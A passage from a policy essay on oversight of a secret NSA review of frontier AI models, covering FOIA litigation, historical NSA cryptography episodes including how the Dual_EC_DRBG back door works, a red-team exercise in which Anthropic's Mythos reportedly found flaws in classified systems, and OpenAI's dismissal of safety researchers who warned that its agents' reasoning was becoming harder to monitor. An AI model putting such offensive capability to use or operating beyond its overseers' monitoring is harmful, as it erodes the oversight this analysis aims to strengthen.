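| House and Senate intelligence committees | The benchmark, the threshold and the scores, if they ask | Members cannot publish secrets on their own |
| NSA's inspector general | The agency's records, testers and test results | Publishes only unclassified summaries; the president can dismiss the holder |
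| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The work of the Treasury, CISA and Commerce; perhaps some of the NSA's | Cannot sue for records of foreign intelligence work |
| Courts | Whatever evidence a lawsuit requires | Somebody with a legal claim has to sue; judges often defer on security |
| Information requests | So far, mostly titles, dates and page counts | Exemptions for secrets, internal advice and business information |
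| Press | What unnamed officials and company staff describe | Reporters cannot check it against the text |

The congressional intelligence committees can see the most. Under the National Security Act, the agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and members need no security clearance. The NSA could argue that testing a commercial product is not an intelligence activity, but the committees would still have leverage because they authorise its budget. What members learn rarely reaches the public. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but could not explain why without revealing secrets. The public found out three months later because Edward Snowden,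 an NSA contractor, gave documents to reporters.

Neither Congress nor the public had seen the rules of the AI review by 1 September 2026, according to a complaint by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that is suing for them, although Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House calls GOLD EAGLE, depends on a 2015 law that shields companies from lawsuits over what they share. An official conceded at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without that shield. It expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, so Congress could make a renewal conditional on seeing the rules.

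The NSA's inspector general is well placed to check the benchmark because the office can read the test records, interview the testers and have experts repeat a sample of their work. Senior officials can halt an inquiry to protect national security, but they must tell the intelligence committees. The office also depends on the president choosing not to dismiss the inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at other agencies, including the Pentagon. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

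Inspectors also need rules to audit against, and fewer rules now cover the agencies' own use of AI. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, points out that NSM-25 came with a framework that banned some uses and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 has no such framework.

GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, can sue for most records, but not for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. It could still examine how the Treasury and Commerce help choose trusted partners. Congress has not always used GAO. In 2008 GAO's head, David Walker, told senators that his staff had office space at the NSA but did not use it because nobody in Congress was asking them to.

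A court can make officials produce their reasons, as Judge Lin did with the Pentagon's memo on Anthropic. But the order gives a developer no right to contest its label, and judges are cautious in security cases. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* reports that the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation early in the case, citing deference to military decisions during the conflict with Iran. A court would probably show the government similar deference if a developer sued after losing customers over a secret score. The government could also invoke the state-secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence and can end a case.

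### Sixty pages

Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists four defendants, not including the NSA. The group wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for early access, but not the classified benchmark.

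The first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of it redacted and learned little beyond the names of two White House officials who took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then agreed with the government on a narrower request, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

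The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The government found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another seven pages are a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse. The remaining 46 pages are 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have a model before its release.

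The listed messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners nearly seven weeks after they finished the framework. The government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists. This suggests that companies propose partners and officials approve them, which would be closer to the joint choice in the order than the process CNBC's sources described in July.

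The main reason for withholding the framework is harder to accept. The government relies partly on a national security exemption that covers only properly classified information, but in August a White House official told reporters that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules allow under certain conditions even after a request has arrived, or the August statement may have been wrong. A judge can read the pages in private and decide whether the exemption applies, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

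Reporters have so far got more information from the government than the lawsuit has produced. But without the text, nobody can confirm which of the two leaked definitions of a covered model is right.

### Hickok's objections

Hickok (2026) predicted much of this in June, in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, mainly objects that an intelligence agency will decide how dangerous a model is, and help decide who gets it early, under a standard that almost nobody can read. Security staff at American power companies or banks may not know how a model scored. Researchers and smaller developers will have no way to learn how the NSA set the threshold or whether it applies it consistently.

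She contrasts this with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria and keeps records that outsiders can eventually examine. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives GAO no role and, in her view, leaves outsiders no way to obtain records through information requests. She adds that the order does not mention privacy and that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify a product for them.

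GAO's powers and the right to request records come from statutes, so an executive order doesn't have to mention them and can't remove them. But events have largely proved her right about information requests. The privacy objection applies more to what the NSA does with models after the review than to the review itself, because questioning a model doesn't give a tester its training data. Her objection about consistency is the most serious, because no outsider could notice if the NSA gave two equally capable models different labels because one developer was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

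The usual argument against publishing the tests is that it would show adversaries what the government can detect, and Hickok accepts this. A Chinese hacking group that knew the benchmark's tasks could see which methods of attack the NSA looks for and choose others. TechRadar's *federal agencies sued amid allegations* reports that the White House also defends keeping parts of the evaluation secret because security tests may contain classified information.

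Semafor's *View* column offers another defence. It argues that there is little to hide yet, because nobody can certify a model as safe, and that the scheme mainly gives the government a head start. The government would want to keep that head start private because it is useful for attack and defence. If this is right, the public should not take the review as assurance that a model is safe.

The argument about adversaries justifies keeping the tasks secret, but not the rules or a general account of the results. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes copying export controls. For decades the government has published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A company can't measure a model's hacking skill as easily as the length of a key, so the public limit for AI would have to be cruder, such as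 training compute or a score on an open test. Developers above that limit would know to expect a review, and the outcome would depend on the classified benchmark.

The government could also publish totals. The DNI already releases yearly statistics on secret surveillance without naming targets. Similar statistics on the number of models tested, the number above the threshold and the average days taken would not reveal any test tasks, but would show if a review never finds anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls more generally for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". CAISI no longer publishes its evaluations, so the public has no federal results to compare with the NSA's.

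### An examiner that wants the models

The NSA defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and it wants frontier models for both jobs. When a model finds a flaw, the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to repair or exploit it. The NSA provides the secretariat for that process.

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The figure does not show how long the agency used a flaw before disclosing it. According to the Washington Post, the NSA kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows and exploited it for more than five years with a tool called EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attackers used it, disrupting hospitals across Britain.

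The voluntary review could give the NSA many more choices about whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. In the imagined release of early 2027, government testers have the model from 1 February to 3 March, before any bank or software maker does. If the NSA found 1,000 flaws in that month and disclosed 91% of them, it would keep up to 90. No published rule settles whether the agency must pass flaws found this way to the clearinghouse.

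The conflict of interest could also affect an agency's decisions. An agency that wants early access has a reason to set the threshold low, and one that already depends on a model has a reason to overlook its faults. The NSA might suggest a safeguard that its own operators could bypass. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done any of this to an AI model.

In December 2013, a panel that President Barack Obama appointed after Snowden's disclosures recommended moving most of the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its main attack and defence divisions, though it set up a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019. The merger has a good justification, since people who break into networks know best how to defend them. Two episodes from cryptography show when outsiders could check this arrangement.

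### The cryptography review of 1981

In the late 1970s, university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods, and the NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt them. In February 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed an experiment in which authors would voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and a five-member panel would advise if the author disagreed. The computer scientist George Davida dissented. The government had briefly imposed a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978, and he thought restraints would damage research without making the country safer.

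The scheme did not stifle the field. In 1985 researchers invented elliptic-curve cryptography, which now protects much of the internet's traffic. Some authors never sent anything to the NSA, and the NSA could not stop them from publishing. Companies were easier to influence. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by its employee Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. The activist John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online.

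Like the AI review, this was a voluntary prepublication check by an agency with its own interest in the outcome. It was tolerable partly because a professor had little to lose by refusing and because anyone could read the paper afterwards. An AI developer may worry about its government contracts and export licences if it refuses, and most developers keep their best models closed. The order also has no equivalent of the advisory panel, though Congress or the White House could easily add one.

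### The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

The other episode went badly. Encryption needs random numbers that an enemy cannot guess, and in 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways of generating them. The NSA had written one of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. The generator keeps a secret number, s. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the result, then multiplies P by s to get the next s.

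The weakness lies in how the designer chose the points P and Q. Suppose he knows a number e for which P = eQ. The generator's output reveals nearly all of the point sQ. In the usual version 16 bits are missing, so a computer can quickly try the possibilities, of which there are at most 65,536. He then multiplies the right one by e. Since e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, he now has the generator's next secret number and can predict everything it will produce, while the output still looks nearly random to everyone else.

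Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007. They did not claim that the NSA knew e, and nobody outside the agency can prove that it did. NIST kept the standard. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had written a weakness into it. NIST then advised against using the generator and withdrew it in 2014. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the security company RSA had received $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

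Someone other than its designer took over the possible back door. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers established that somebody had replaced Juniper's version of Q with another. Whoever held the number matching the new Q could read traffic that customers believed was private.

An older case counts in the NSA's favour. In the 1970s the agency influenced the design of the Data Encryption Standard, and many researchers suspected a back door in the tables at its core. When academics published a powerful new kind of attack around 1990, they found that those tables resisted it unusually well. But the NSA had also pressed for a short key, which made the standard easier to break by trying every possible key.

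Outsiders could reach both verdicts because the algorithms were public. Researchers could not examine a secret benchmark the way they examined Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007. Even with the algorithm public, NIST took six years to act on the warning about it, partly because it had relied on the NSA's expertise and had too few cryptographers of its own. CAISI's small budget puts it in a similar position.

CNA reported that on 3 December officials and the six accord companies repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA helped make that assessment, although it benefits when some foreign encryption stays weak. The assurance is more credible than one from the NSA alone, because the companies know what they discovered and could object if the assessment were badly wrong, but outside cryptographers still can't check it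 and have to take it on trust.

### Senator Warner's claim about Mythos

Secret evidence can also cause alarm. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued at a Banking Committee hearing for mandatory tests of frontier models. He said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

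Twelve days later a US official confirmed part of it, saying that one of Anthropic's models had found flaws in classified systems. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, adds that this happened in a red-team exercise, not an outside breach. The official's claim that the model found flaws in some systems is much weaker than the earlier claim that it broke into almost all of them.

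The Economist quoted Warner, and social media users took the quotation to mean that the NSA had been hacked. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then wrote that it would be a mistake to read Warner literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Joshi regretted leaving out caveats. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, though this was his judgement and not a description of the test.

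In a letter about the June export directive, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them used such models at work and wanted access restored, and they were not assessing the NSA's exercise. Their view is compatible with Warner's. If other models could also get into classified networks, the networks would be at greater risk, and restricting Mythos would help less.

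Rudd's reported statement has some credibility because it embarrasses his own agency. But its meaning depends on whether the testers started with an employee's password or from outside, and whether Mythos worked alone or with an expert choosing each step, which are both unknown. Most importantly, nobody has said how long the same team needed without Mythos. If good human testers usually get in within a day, "hours" is a modest improvement.

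Publishing the full report would show enemies which networks are weak. Without naming any system, an unclassified summary could still state what access the testers started with, how much humans helped, and how long the work would take without the model. Warner was asking Congress to legislate, so members outside the Intelligence Committee needed at least those details to judge his argument.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

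Staff at the developers may notice dangers that the agencies miss. In the days around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They published a letter to the company's safety bodies on 8 October, and OpenAI replied the next day.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes posts in which he wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge. By his account, the only reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR, and he received no details and nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the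 ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the letter's claim that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers say they coordinated outside contacts with executives and board members, and deny being the source of an article about new OpenAI designs that are harder to monitor. They also say that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive.

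OpenAI gave a different account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces its statement, which says that an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns, and said that it forgives good-faith mistakes. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company did agree with the researchers that preserving the ability to monitor models needs a commitment from the whole industry.

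Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI may have a good reason for not describing the information involved, but without that description outsiders can't check its account. The researchers know what they did but can only infer the company's motive. Both sides could be partly right, since a company that closely scrutinizes people who annoyed it may find a real violation.

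The timing may explain OpenAI's severity. OpenAI found the hidden recorder in its conference room on 30 September and, according to The Straits Times, claims that the engineer meant to plant more. No public evidence connects the two cases, but managers who have just found a microphone are likely to be less patient about documents leaving the company. One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to drop METR. So far it has not, and it has since named METR among its four outside assessors.

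The dispute could affect other staff even after it ends. Wang wrote that the three were not the first. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites 2024 reports that OpenAI dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks. Another safety researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company.

### What the law protects

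| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, some colleagues |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected violations of law | Government bodies, superiors |
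| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Suspected violations of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies, superiors |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Employees and contractors | Violations, lapses that could allow theft of AI technology, failure to deal with serious dangers | Federal regulators, Congress, superiors |
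| Federal intelligence whistleblower laws | Intelligence staff and contractors | Serious abuses or violations in intelligence work | Inspectors general, then the intelligence committees |

Neither METR nor a newspaper fits any of the categories in the last column. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for what he told METR, SB 53 probably would not help him. But if he could show that his internal warnings contributed to his dismissal and concerned a danger as the law defines it, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. He would also have to show that the law covers his job, which seems likely for a safety researcher.

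SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly reports to directors. The law's main gap is that it covers only certain employees. An ordinary engineer who notices a weakened filter may not qualify, and the outside assessors OpenAI has admitted are not its employees. New York's older law is broader, but most frontier developers are headquartered in California.

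Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would protect an engineer who reported that model weights had been left unsecured on laptops, even if no law forbade leaving them there. It would also stop employers from using contracts to waive these rights. A successful complainant could get their job back with double back pay. The AI Incident Reporting Act, separate legislation that De Mooy describes, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress after it received a report of a serious incident. But a company may leave out of its report what a worried employee would include.

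The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person from liability for revealing a trade secret if they disclose it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that are legal. This limit matters for frontier AI because few federal rules apply to it.

### Reporting a classified danger

Suppose an engineer with a security clearance helps the NSA run its benchmark on the imagined model. On 20 February she becomes convinced that the test misses a serious danger. She cannot tell most of her colleagues. If she counts as a contractor to the agency, she can write to its inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees, so they would have it by 13 March, 18 days before the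 public release.

This route has two weak points. A developer that volunteers its model may not be a contractor, so its staff could have classified knowledge without the protection that contractors' staff have. The complaint must also concern an intelligence activity, and a bad test of a commercial product might not qualify. A similar question of definition arose in 2019, when the acting DNI at first withheld a complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president because government lawyers decided that it fell outside the law. The committees learned that it existed from the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, whom Trump dismissed the following April.

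If the engineer went to a reporter, she would risk prosecution under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in prison in 2018 for sending one classified report to a news site. A rule that protected developers' cleared staff and let them lawfully disclose classified information to the intelligence committees would close most of this gap without making secrets public.

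### When a warning looks like theft

A whistleblower can behave just as a spy would. An engineer who suspects that a colleague has exempted one customer from a safety filter might open another team's logs, copy 40 pages and contact a state official. Monitoring software would flag the unusual search and the copying, and a security officer would be right to ask questions. But if she copied nothing, her own account would be the only evidence she had, and the company might delete the logs before anyone looked at them.

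In a June 2024 interview, Aschenbrenner said he had warned OpenAI's board that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and that OpenAI later dismissed him for sharing a planning document with outside researchers. He said he had removed the sensitive parts and that such sharing was normal at the time. OpenAI said his warnings had not led to his dismissal. As in 2026, the dispute was over what the company's rules had allowed.

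Clear rules would prevent some of these disputes and make the rest easier to judge. A company can list the outside groups that staff may talk to, specify what staff may share with them, and put any changes in writing. Staff with serious suspicions also need a way to secure evidence without taking it. An employee could tell the attorney general where a log is stored, and the state could order the company to preserve it. She would not need to copy 40 pages, and a thief would find it harder to pose as a whistleblower.

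Anonymity is harder to protect. If only three people opened a file in the past month, a company can use its access logs to guess who complained about that file. The team that handles complaints should therefore be separate from the team that monitors employees, and should not have to tell the monitoring team which file a complaint is about.

Dismissals need an outside check too, because a company can always cite confidential information that nobody else may see. An arbitrator or retired judge with access to the evidence could decide within a few weeks whether a violation was real and whether the company had punished similar ones before. OpenAI could offer the three researchers this review without publishing any internal documents, and accepting it would not require them to admit wrongdoing.
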